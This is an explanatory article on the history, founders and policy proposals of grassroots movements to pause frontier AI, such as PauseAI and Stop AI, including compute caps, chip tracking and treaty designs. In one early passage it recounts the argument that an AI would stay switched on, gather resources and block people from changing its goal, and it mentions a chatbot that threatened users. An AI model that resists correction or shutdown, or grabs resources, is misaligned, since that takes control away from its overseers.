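# Grassroots movements to pause AI, founded after ChatGPT

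## Why was there no public movement to pause AI before 2023?

Since 2023, volunteers in several countries have protested and lobbied to halt development of the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. Their best known groups are PauseAI, which started in May 2023; PauseAI US, its independent American counterpart; and Stop AI, which broke away in 2024 to practise nonviolent civil disobedience. Campaigners use "pause" to mean a halt to training AI systems above some level of capability or computing power until stated conditions are met.

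Grassroots movements to pause AI target frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of training stronger ones. They mainly fear existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers had been writing about that risk for two decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but hardly any of them had tried to build a public movement to stop the technology. When one appeared, most of its volunteers came from outside the researchers' field.

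### The people who worried first

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) dates the start of formal work on AI safety to the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI. The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012, turned only later to the ways such a system could go wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

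Their central argument was that an AI could be dangerous without being malicious. A system with almost any goal will do better at it if it stays switched on, gathers resources and stops people from changing the goal, and intelligence doesn't guarantee that the goal is humane. Bostrom gave the example of an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory and blocks anyone who tries to interfere.

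Many safety researchers went to work for the companies building AI. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, organisations such as DeepMind offered them more resources, research time and prestige in the early 2010s than universities could. By August 2022, two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest AI developers. In an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander compared this to Exxon and Greenpeace being two branches of one friendly "fossil fuel community" whose members all went to the same parties. Much of AI safety's money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

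### The quiet norms

Before 2023, people worried about extinction risk from AI mostly raised it with researchers, companies and officials rather than the general public. Their arguments were still publicly available. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) got a fair amount of press coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and Yudkowsky and others made their case on public websites. But almost nobody tried to organise those readers politically.

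One example is a January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, where the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gathered AI researchers, company leaders and other experts. To encourage candour, the organisers admitted no journalists and allowed people to share a talk only with the speaker's permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). More than 8,000 people signed the open letter for safe and beneficial AI that followed. One of the people behind the letter complained in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) that the media had described it as "apocalyptic" within a day, and that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI without a picture of a robot with a gun.

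The fear of ridicule had some basis. Burden and colleagues recall that even Martin Rees, an astronomer who took human extinction seriously enough to write a book about it, had placed two well-known forecasters of runaway machine intelligence on the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in their predictions to belief in the Rapture. Researchers who wanted mainstream computer scientists to work on safety problems had good reason to avoid that reputation.

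In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to EA that is now called Coefficient Giving, would make the subject a priority. The announcement also contained one of the plainest written cases for reticence. Karnofsky warned that publicity could lead to crude media coverage and then to premature regulation, and that AI researchers who opposed such regulation could become hostile to any discussion of risk. He thought regulation at that time would probably slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He was also wary of paying people to study the misuse of AI, because they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible. His staff had asked 35 AI researchers to discuss the plans, making a particular effort to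 find sceptics, and had spoken with 25 of them.

The strength of this argument depended heavily on how far off dangerous AI seemed. Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 percent chance of AI as consequential as the industrial revolution within 20 years, so regulation could easily have come too early. Expecting such systems within a decade shifts the concern from regulating too early toward regulating too late. At least one researcher who had argued for years against calling for bans cited this as a reason for changing their mind in 2022, after their median forecast moved from about 2040 to about 2030.

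Other reasons circulated too. People worried that AI risk would become a partisan cause, and pointed to climate change, where many American politicians oppose action because the other party demands it. Some feared that warnings would work as advertising, since a listener who hears that a machine could confer control over the future may decide to build it. The career of Musk's interest is at least suggestive here. He praised *Superintelligence*, paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's first safety grants, and by 2016, as Karnofsky noted, was putting his time and money into OpenAI, the organisation that would later release ChatGPT. (Musk presented OpenAI as a way to reduce the danger, so the example doesn't prove that silence would have been better.)

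Another reason was the wish to keep access to AI developers. One version of this argument compared AI with oil. Governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists are nearly unanimous, and AI had no equivalent group of scientists outside the industry, only the industry's own engineers. On this view, it was better to win the engineers over first and avoid antagonising them with talk of bans. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, likewise treated the task as motivating AI developers to choose beneficial designs, and emphasised the social psychology of researchers.

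People in AI knew how to campaign, but they were reticent about doing so on safety. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes researchers joining an international campaign against autonomous weapons, which included viral videos and an open letter signed by 4,500 AI and robotics researchers. Fifty people pledged to boycott a South Korean university over its work with an arms company. At Google, 3,000 employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract, which the company then declined to renew. On safety, Belfield lists only expert letters, statements of principles, new research centres and advice to governments.

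### A habit or a taboo?

The quiet norms seem never to have been written down as rules. Karnofsky listed dangers for a funder to weigh and forbade nothing, but a large funder's caution can still shape what a small field does. *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, an online guide for newcomers, describes the field as historically "very cautious about outreach (possibly too much so)", for fear of bad first impressions and "badly aimed mass attention". In 2022 some participants in the field's online forums called the idea of slowing AI taboo. Others replied that they had discussed it for years and simply disagreed with it. Both accounts could be honest, since people in different parts of the community may have had different experiences.

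Lack of preparation also played a part. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* acknowledges that the field had worked hard to reach experts in neighbouring fields, but asks why nobody had planned how to persuade the wider public before the spring of 2023. One answer is that the field was tiny, most of its members were technical people, and for years few voters had thought about AI. The field's norms can't explain why outsiders did not organise, since outsiders had never agreed to them and mostly had nothing to organise against.

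### Katja Grace questions the norms

On 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the AI risk researcher Katja Grace (2022) addressed the reasons for not trying to slow AI down one by one in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She agreed that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the topic, though she noted that she was only one observer of a large community. She saw a double standard in colleagues who would spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine but dismiss coordinating a lot of people as hopelessly ambitious.

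One familiar objection was that AI was an arms race, which reckless developers would win if careful ones slowed down. Grace answered with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. In that game, building is always the better choice. But if any building at all carries a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, a loss of ten to each player, then building alone yields −1 on average, against 0 if neither builds. If the other player builds regardless, building yields −6 and holding back yields −10. So each player should do whatever the other does, and a player who can expect restraint has no reason to race. As the chance of ruin rises further, building stops making sense even against a rival who builds. Grace said she had made the numbers up, but the game shows that calling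 AI a race assumes particular probabilities and payoffs, which have to be argued for.

On access, Grace quoted the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who feared that a push for regulation would make AI researchers see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Grace thought many AI researchers would welcome caution, because the median respondent in a survey of them put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 percent. She also objected to calling such a push a betrayal. If the companies might punish safety researchers for it, she argued, people should call that a threat of punishment, not a matter of loyalty.

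Her reply that mattered most for what came later was made almost in passing. If campaigning would wreck relations between safety researchers and AI companies, she argued, people outside the safety community could do it instead. Many of them had a stake in the outcome, and her list of mild ways to slow AI included going on television, writing opinion pieces and helping people who were already worried to organise. She doubted that the public would be hard to convince, based mostly on chats with Uber drivers, a makeup artist and her therapist. This is thin evidence, and she said she had little confidence in it. She concluded only that some attempt to slow AI was probably worthwhile and that the subject at least deserved thought.

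### Inside game and outside game

Activists distinguish between the inside game, which is seeking change by working within companies and governments or advising them, and the outside game, which is putting public pressure on them through protests, petitions and lobbying by constituents. Holly Elmore, who came to AI from animal advocacy and went on to lead PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that the AI safety field had been playing only the inside game.

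Elmore pointed out that in animal advocacy, her old cause, some groups cooperate with companies while others pressure them, and some do both. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, celebrates when the meat producer Tyson Foods invests in a start-up that grows meat from cells. The Humane League negotiates welfare pledges with companies, but it also holds protests and targets Tyson on social media. More radical activists, from Direct Action Everywhere, may break into a farm at night, take some animals and film the rest. In Elmore's account, pressure makes the negotiations work, because a company signs a pledge when signing looks better than having activists with cameras outside its gates.

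She attributed the lopsidedness of AI safety largely to history. For years AI risk lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies mainstream opinion treats as open to discussion, and during that time only the inside game had much chance of success. This seems a fair reading of the years before ChatGPT. Her analogy is weaker as a forecast, because a meat company can agree to larger cages and still sell meat, whereas a pause would stop an AI company from doing what it exists to do.

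### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser use a capable AI system, so people worried about AI no longer had to start from a philosopher's thought experiment. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing that threatened some users and declared its love to a reporter. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes a media furore that seemed to persuade some sceptics. This is one observer's impression, but the piece also urged safety researchers to prepare for the next public scare, which marks a change of mood. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and people could now see how fast the technology was improving.

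GPT-4 also provided a clear threshold for a pause. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, which had kept journalists out of its Puerto Rico meeting eight years earlier, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Its signatories included Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. No laboratory paused, but the letter gave the public a demand short enough for a placard, and people without expertise could cite its eminent signatories when someone called the demand absurd.

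A week later Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* magazine that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt, with states prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and he told a general readership that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a superhuman AI under present conditions. Coming from a founder of the field, the article thoroughly broke the norms of keeping quiet. It also made a six-month pause look moderate and gave readers who believed him reason to ask what they could do themselves.

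On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. The statement did not propose a pause or any particular law, but it made campaigners much harder to ridicule, because they could now quote the companies' own chief executives on the danger. Within about a week, Joe Biden and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, cited the pioneers' warning when they agreed to work together on AI safety. PauseAI had been founded a few weeks earlier.

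## Who founded the groups, and what moved them to act?

Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, was a Dutch software entrepreneur who did not work in AI research. He had co-founded Argu, an online platform for involving citizens in political decisions, and ran Ontola, a company whose software aims to give people more control over their data. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold and started the group in Utrecht in May 2023 because he could no longer ignore the existential risk from AI.

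Meindertsma told the podcast host Greenberg (2024), in *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it*, that he had treated AI safety as an interesting abstraction for about seven years. He had assumed that the danger lay beyond his lifetime and that somebody else would deal with it. GPT-3 and then GPT-4 changed his mind, and around the launch of GPT-4 he cried every few days for about two months. He came to see this as grief, like the sadness after a diagnosis of a dangerous disease.

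He told this story a year later, when he led a group that was looking for recruits, and people tend to make such stories neater as they retell them. But the dates fit, since two months after GPT-4's launch on 14 March is mid-May.

Meindertsma was frustrated that people could accept the risk as real and carry on as before. Some told him it was science fiction, others that they would rather not think about it or that it wouldn't matter because everyone would be dead. He suspected people shut out bad news when they can do nothing about it, and would believe it more readily if they were also given something to do, such as writing to a representative or joining a protest. PauseAI was his attempt to offer that. Taking action was also part of how he coped.

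His trade influenced which danger he talked about most. GPT-4 could already find some security holes in software, and he expected later systems to find many that the software's makers had missed. He put the price of one such unknown hole at about $100,000. If AI cut that to a few cents, most people would use it to repair their software, but repairs take weeks, and a few attackers could do enormous damage in the meantime. This worry doesn't depend on an AI having goals of its own, which may have made it easier to explain to strangers than the older arguments about paperclips.

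### Two very small protests

PauseAI counts a protest in Brussels on 23 May 2023 as its first public action. A few volunteers stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office while the company hosted an event on AI. They chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and, in their view, was racing Google and Anthropic to build the most powerful systems.

Their main request was for a summit. In its press release, PauseAI (2023) argued that no company would give up its competitive position by stopping voluntarily, so governments had to impose a pause. Governments needed to meet because each had reasons not to go first. PauseAI also said that half of AI researchers saw a 10 percent or greater chance that superhuman AI would end humanity, and that nobody would board a plane if half its engineers thought it that likely to crash. This was the strongest version of the survey evidence, since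 Grace had cited a median of 5 to 10 percent.

Meindertsma had told a journalist beforehand that the Brussels protest would probably be the first anti-AI protest in the world. He counted seven participants. Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, counted five, one of them with a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". Meindertsma thought the Politico headline was fair, since none of them were professional protesters. The protest received a lot of attention for such a small gathering. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, an analysis of campaigns against genetically modified food, likewise judged that AI protests had received far more coverage than their size would suggest.

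The first London protest may have taken place four days before the one in Brussels. PauseAI (2023) advertised a protest outside Google DeepMind's offices for Friday 19 May and a second for the following Monday evening. The organiser was Alistair Stewart. In his forum profile, *Alistair Stewart*, he described himself as a master's student at University College London interested in animal ethics, AI risk and direct action. He hoped that up to 30 people would come and that the protests would become regular, perhaps weekly. He promised a lawful event with a humorous tone and possibly costumes. He planned to recruit that weekend outside an effective altruism conference in London.

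Stewart intended to hand out copies of the March letter and perhaps Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. He decided against printing placards in bulk, partly for lack of time and partly because he wasn't sure which messages would work best. (Few protest movements can have worried about this before their first protest.)

One person joined him. Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that "there were just the two of us". They had a table, a banner, academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*. Loubser recalled two years later, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, that a local newspaper had covered the protest at the time, so the story doesn't rest on Miller's memory alone.

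The low turnout at King's Cross suggests that there was little demand for street protest in May 2023, even if some people wanted other kinds of public action. London already had many people who worried about AI, and Stewart had advertised on forums that they read. If large numbers of them had been waiting for somebody to organise a protest, more than one would probably have come, even at short notice.

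Stewart kept going, and in October he told Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, that he was motivated less by optimism or pessimism than by "a sense of fear and injustice". In his view, companies were building a very powerful technology that the public did not understand, without being nearly open enough about it. He worried about lost jobs, disinformation and cheap mass surveillance by governments, as well as human extinction. In an online discussion, he argued that people could support a moratorium without believing that AI would kill everyone. His case for protest covered more harms than Meindertsma's plane comparison.

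Miller came from closer to the AI safety field. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes him as an AI safety researcher studying for a doctorate at Oxford, with a background in EA. He told Foot that he had been trying since 2023 to get people who cared about AI safety to stand up against the race. But organising remained a sideline for a long time. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), the group's director says he began spending most of his time on it about a year earlier, and had largely run the British chapter by himself until then.

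In the spring of 2024, a PauseAI campaigner argued that technical safety research needed new ideas that might not arrive in time and policy work needed the agreement of people in power, while protesters needed neither and could follow detailed instructions left by earlier movements. The campaigner said the skill protesting required was a willingness to do something weird, so researchers were wrong to claim they had no comparative advantage in it. The campaigner hoped that a small group formed early would be ready when AI began to threaten people's jobs and the wider public took notice.

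### Holly Elmore and PauseAI US

Holly Elmore had known about AI safety for much longer than most of the new campaigners. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she helped to organise the effective altruism (EA) movement from 2014 to 2020. She then researched wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In an interview with The Inside View, *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said that she had been hearing about AI safety through EA for ten years. She began working on it herself in April 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute's letter.

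The public's reaction moved Elmore to act. The field had long assumed that voters and politicians would dismiss the issue, but polls now showed strong support for regulating AI. She concluded that the main argument for keeping quiet no longer held, and she expected others in the field to see public advocacy as the obvious next step. They were less keen than she had hoped, so she took it up herself.

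Her motives were also moral. In a short statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, she wrote that she felt a duty "deep in my bones" to protect sentient creatures, and that after the letter she saw a way to do so that nobody was trying. The same duty had earlier led her to work on animals.

Elmore also thought that the safety field's closeness to AI companies misled the public, because people who saw safety researchers working happily inside those companies would reasonably conclude that the danger could not be so great. A protest outside a company's offices made it clear who was objecting and to what.

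Some people in established organisations advised Elmore to wait for a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to alarm the public but not to wipe it out. They expected that people would then rise up and advocacy would be easy. Elmore agreed that it would be easier then, but she thought movements that look spontaneous usually depend on people who have already organised. She also wasn't counting on a warning shot, since the first serious accident might kill everyone.

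Elmore also saw the temperament of people in technology as an obstacle. Many of them found protests embarrassing and believed that a poorly attended one made its organisers look weak. She replied that everything she had organised had started small and grown. That is a fair answer to the embarrassment, but it doesn't show how many small protests never grow.

Elmore's own first protest took place on 29 September 2023 outside the San Francisco office of Meta, the owner of Facebook, as advertised in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023). Meta was releasing the weights of its language models, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, so that anyone could download and run them. The protesters objected that nobody can take weights back once they are public. By Elmore's count, 25 people came. She could barely cope with the interest from journalists, and she suspected that many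 of them already had something they wanted to write about Meta.

A second protest, held in a San Francisco park in October, was less successful with the press. It was one of seven around the world ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit. Elmore guessed that journalists found a message about a distant summit harder to follow than a dispute with a company, which was partly why she chose OpenAI as her next target.

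Elmore worked as an individual organiser before PauseAI US existed. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she explained that private donations of roughly $400 to $10,000 each and a grant from a funder called Lightspeed had allowed her to quit her job. According to PauseAI, PauseAI US was registered in California on 24 January 2024, and PauseAI UK became a company on 28 December 2023. Because the organising began before the registration, *The moral critic of the AI industry* (2025) dates the American group to "2023/2024".

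The British chapter operated for its first years as a division of PauseAI Global, the international body that grew out of Meindertsma's group in Utrecht. PauseAI US is independent and cooperates with the other chapters only informally. Meindertsma now chairs PauseAI Global's board, and Maxime Fournes is its chief executive.

### The smaller groups of 2023

Nik Samoylov's Campaign for AI Safety, another volunteer effort alongside PauseAI, was already active by mid-May 2023, when Stewart's plan for the London protest pointed volunteers to the campaign's tests of different messages.

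In a newsletter reposted as *An Update On The Campaign For AI Safety Dot Org*, Samoylov reported that the campaign had $2,073.24 in its account, less than it spent in a week. He was using surveys to find out which arguments and billboards persuaded people to support a moratorium, and he hoped to turn the results into a handbook for other campaigners. He also ran a test advertisement on two radio stations in Cairns, in northern Australia, and learned that an advertisement about AI has to mention AI several times because some listeners tune in halfway through.

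The campaign also tried to influence governments. Samoylov reported in *Update from Campaign for AI Safety* that volunteers had answered a request for information on AI models from Britain's competition regulator. They later commented on a Canadian code of practice for generative AI. In *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*, Samoylov (2023) asked supporters to sign his petition to the Australian parliament and to join a PauseAI protest in Melbourne, where OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was due to speak.

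By October 2023 the campaign was paying for a few billboards in London ahead of the summit and promoting PauseAI's protests, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023). It is unclear what happened to the campaign after that. It and PauseAI shared volunteers from the start. Samoylov sent Australian supporters both to his messaging group, AGI Moratorium HQ, which had more than 160 members, and to PauseAI's chat server. Counting the organisations active in 2023 therefore overstates how many separate groups of people there were.

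Other people took up the cause without founding a protest group. John Sherman, an American journalist who had won a national Emmy and then started a video agency, read Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* in March 2023. According to PauseAI US (2024), the article changed his life. The son of a nuclear arms-control negotiator, he had grown up believing that people could solve the most serious problems. In November he launched a podcast, *For Humanity*, to explain the risk to a general audience.

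In the Netherlands, Otto Barten already directed the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate. In 2023, he and Meindertsma wrote an article on pausing AI, in which they presented the extinction statement as a sign that the danger was now widely recognised. Barten also joined PauseAI's board. So Meindertsma had some existing work to build on, though few people in the Netherlands or elsewhere were trying to involve the general public.

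Stop AI followed in 2024, when Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter left PauseAI's orbit because its leaders would not let them break the law.

### A professional contrast

ControlAI also began in 2023 and warns of extinction as bluntly as the protest groups do, but it lobbies politicians and produces polished advertising rather than organising demonstrations. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI start-up run by Connor Leahy, who had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a collective that built and released open language models. Transformer calls ControlAI the most professionalised of the activist groups.

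The difference in resources was already obvious at the British summit in November 2023. Samoylov rented a few billboards, while ControlAI flew a blimp over the event. ControlAI had also commissioned a YouGov poll, which a volunteer group would have struggled to pay for. In the poll, 60 percent of British respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

ControlAI's lobbying resembles the work of the field's traditional insiders, but the group's leaders have little affection for them. Their plan for influencing institutions devotes more than 500 words to criticising Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. ControlAI shows that a group could reject the field's norm of working quietly without holding street protests. That makes it harder to attribute the volunteer protests simply to a lack of alternatives, at least after the first few months.

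### Insiders, outsiders and the spring of 2023

The founders were closer to AI safety than the movement's image as a public uprising might suggest. Elmore and Miller came from EA or AI safety, and Stewart had at least loose ties to both. Meindertsma came from outside but had been reading about the field for seven years. Sherman is the clearest case of a complete outsider drawn in by the news of 2023.

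The insiders among the founders were a master's student, a young safety researcher and a specialist in wild animals. They did not run institutes or advise ministers, so they had less access to lose by protesting. Two of them also knew animal advocacy, where small protests against large companies are routine, so a protest of two people, or 25, may have seemed less absurd to them than it did to many engineers.

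Meindertsma told Greenberg in 2024 that many of the early protesters were software or AI engineers, which he wanted to change. By 2026 the British group reported that a large fraction of its members had never taken part in grassroots campaigning before, though we can't tell from this how many still worked in technology.

The founders' stories are most alike in their timing. Meindertsma was shaken by GPT-4, Elmore by the letter and the polls, and Sherman by Yudkowsky's article, all of which appeared within a few weeks of each other in the spring of 2023. None of the three says they decided to act when ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT had made AI familiar, but they acted once a stronger model arrived and prominent people said publicly that it was time to stop.

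Meindertsma wanted to give frightened people something to do, while Elmore saw public action as a strategy that her own field was neglecting. She has since become one of the field's harshest critics. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith, formerly of Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he would join Anthropic, she publicly called him a "sellout" and dismissed his explanation as "grade A cope".

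| Group | Founders | Start | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for AI Safety | Nik Samoylov | By mid-May 2023 | Online; active in Australia and Britain |
| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma | May 2023 | Utrecht |
| PauseAI UK | Alistair Stewart and Joseph Miller | First protest May 2023; company December 2023 | London |
| PauseAI US | Holly Elmore | First protest September 2023; registered January 2024 | California |
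| ControlAI | Offshoot of Connor Leahy's company Conjecture | 2023 | Britain |
| Stop AI | Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter | 2024 | San Francisco |

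## What exactly do they want paused, and is it a good policy?

All the protest groups want companies to stop training stronger AI systems, but they disagree about how strong is too strong and whether training should ever resume. PauseAI has published an outline of a treaty, while Stop the AI Race, a newer group, states its demand in one sentence.

### PauseAI's treaty

PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty that would ban training any general-purpose system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety is guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it has over 10^12 parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), takes over 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) swapped the comparison with GPT-4 for a score of 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects.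 Many models have since passed that score, including some that are free to download, so the treaty would now halt work on systems well below the most advanced ones. Narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer from images, would stay legal.

An international AI safety agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would decide whether to approve deployments and any new training run above a size that PauseAI tentatively put at a billion parameters. Models that small can run on a phone, so the agency would have to review much harmless work. The 2024 version called for every UN member state to sign. Four months later PauseAI wanted a faster process that included the United States and China and that no single country could veto. PauseAI (2026) added that a large enough coalition of countries could block even a safe superhuman system if they objected to its instructions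 or values.

The pause would end once people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI accepts that this may never happen, and in that case it wants the pause to be permanent.

Enforcement would rely on controlling chips. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, training GPT-4 took 25,000 Nvidia chips that cost about $10,000 each, or about $250 million in total. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces roughly 90 percent of modern AI chips. Governments could register the chips and require built-in software that stops them running for long without a licence. At a protest in Amsterdam in December 2025, PauseAI demanded that ASML supply only customers who accept a moratorium on superintelligence, submit to independent checks and require the same of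 their own business customers. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), including Meindertsma, developed the idea of enforcement through chips into a framework for a "Compute Pause Button".

PauseAI lists ten ways to detect violations of a pause and admits that each has faults. Satellites can spot the heat of a data centre, but its owner can build it underground. Customs records miss chips that a country makes for itself, inspectors need the host country's consent, and a chip can report a false location. The plan's main strength is that anyone running a large secret project would have to defeat several methods at once.

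The 2024 proposal urged the United States, or even California alone, to start a pause immediately, though PauseAI still held that a lasting pause had to be global. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as a tool and would back a better one if it appeared.

### A moratorium, a ban and a promise

Elmore called in 2023 for a global, indefinite moratorium on frontier models until it is safe to proceed. She deliberately left out most of the details of how it would work, because she thinks legislators should settle them and campaigners should show what the public wants the law to achieve. Companies would have to prove their products safe, but she did not say to whom. She expected cheating to be visible because there were few developers and Nvidia had a near monopoly on chips. PauseAI US now campaigns for a treaty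 but expects most of its benefit to come from making milder measures politically possible.

Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI smarter than humans. Companies would have to destroy every model as capable as GPT-4, and governments would track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons. A new US agency, staffed only by people who believe the problem of controlling a superhuman system is unsolvable, would protect the public from AI. Stop AI opposes ever lifting the ban because it believes no experiment can show that such a system will stay safe forever.

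That position is at least consistent, but Stop AI is careless with numbers. After a first cap of 10^25 FLOP, it would phase out every neural network trained with more than 10^12 FLOP, a limit ten trillion times lower. A modern graphics card can perform 10^12 operations in under a second. Stop AI compares the figure to the speed of the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, so it has probably confused a total number of operations with a number per second. Taken literally, the cap would outlaw almost all machine learning. Stop AI plans to win in America first and then help people in China and Russia resist their governments peacefully, but this would not catch a secret laboratory.

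Stop the AI Race asks for much less. It wants the chief executive of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). Sloan joined the San Francisco march in July 2026 because he liked that the protest had a clear objective that somebody could conceivably meet.

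The demand follows the logic of Grace's game, in which each player should copy the other once the chance of ruin is high enough. An executive who makes the promise gives up nothing until everyone else stops too. Before an earlier march in March 2026, the organisers pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would be open to a conditional pause (SFist, 2026). The Anthropic Institute has since written that it expects Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so (quoted in Sloan).

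But the promise leaves open what counts as frontier development, who judges whether a rival has credibly stopped, and when work may resume. Any major lab could also block the arrangement by refusing, and SFist wrote that it seemed impossible to get every Chinese company to agree. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly concluded from Anthropic's position that both the United States and China would have to take part. A company can also go back on its promise. The organisers themselves complained that Anthropic had in February dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

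| Group | What stops | Who decides | How to catch cheats | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of general-purpose systems above roughly GPT-4's level | International agency and member states | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers and other checks | Safety and democratic control; perhaps never |
| Elmore and PauseAI US | Development of frontier models | Governments, by treaty; companies must prove safety | Few developers and few chip suppliers | When it is safe to proceed |
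| Stop AI | All general-purpose AI, including existing models | Governments | Hardware tracking | Nothing |
| Stop the AI Race | Frontier development at every major lab | Chief executives | Rivals must stop "credibly"; no method given | Not stated |

### Would a pause store up a dangerous jump?

In September 2023 the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, hosted a debate among researchers and campaigners about pausing AI. Several contributors worried about hardware overhang, the unused computing power or better algorithms that would build up during a pause. When the pause ended, companies could use all of it at once, and the next model might be far stronger than anything people had learned to control.

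Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2023 that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about 2.5-fold each year, while the same money bought about 1.3 times as much computing power. If both trends continued through a five-year pause, a rough calculation suggests that the same money would buy nearly 400 times as much effective training at the end as at the start. The real figure would probably be lower, because much of the funding for this progress comes from the race that a pause would stop.

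The same trend undermines a fixed cap. After five years of better algorithms, a training run just under 10^25 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that once took about 10^27. An agency would have to lower its cap about a hundredfold to keep capabilities where they were.

Elmore conceded that an overhang could conceivably make a pause too dangerous, though she expected the extra time for safety research to outweigh the danger. As one remedy, she mentioned letting the permitted amount of computing power rise on a schedule so that it doesn't jump when the pause ends, which would turn the pause into a slowdown. PauseAI would instead consider limiting both the publication of more efficient training methods and improvements in chips. *We need a hardware moratorium now* goes further and proposes that companies stop making and selling new AI chips for training centres, on the grounds that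 a chip factory is much harder to hide than a data centre. Even then, researchers could use the chips they already had to look for better algorithms.

Overhang is therefore a serious objection to a short pause that only caps training. It is a weaker objection to a treaty that also covers chips and research, but such a treaty would be much more intrusive.

### Illegal and foreign laboratories

Belrose (2023) argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a global pause was unlikely and that even a successful one would do more harm than good. According to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, excerpted in *Nora Belrose*, she predicted that illegal labs in pausing countries would train their models remotely on hardware in countries that had not paused. These labs would presumably care less about safety than the companies they replaced.

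The most developed answer comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's old institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and assumes that its members would not trust one another. Members would track AI chips and how their owners use them. The paper suggests monitoring training runs from 10^22 FLOP and forbidding them above 10^24, a tenth of PauseAI's limit. Training remotely would be a poor way to evade the limit, because frontier work needs thousands of chips wherever the programmers are, and inspectors would track the chips. The agreement would be weakest against a country that stayed outside it and still got chips.

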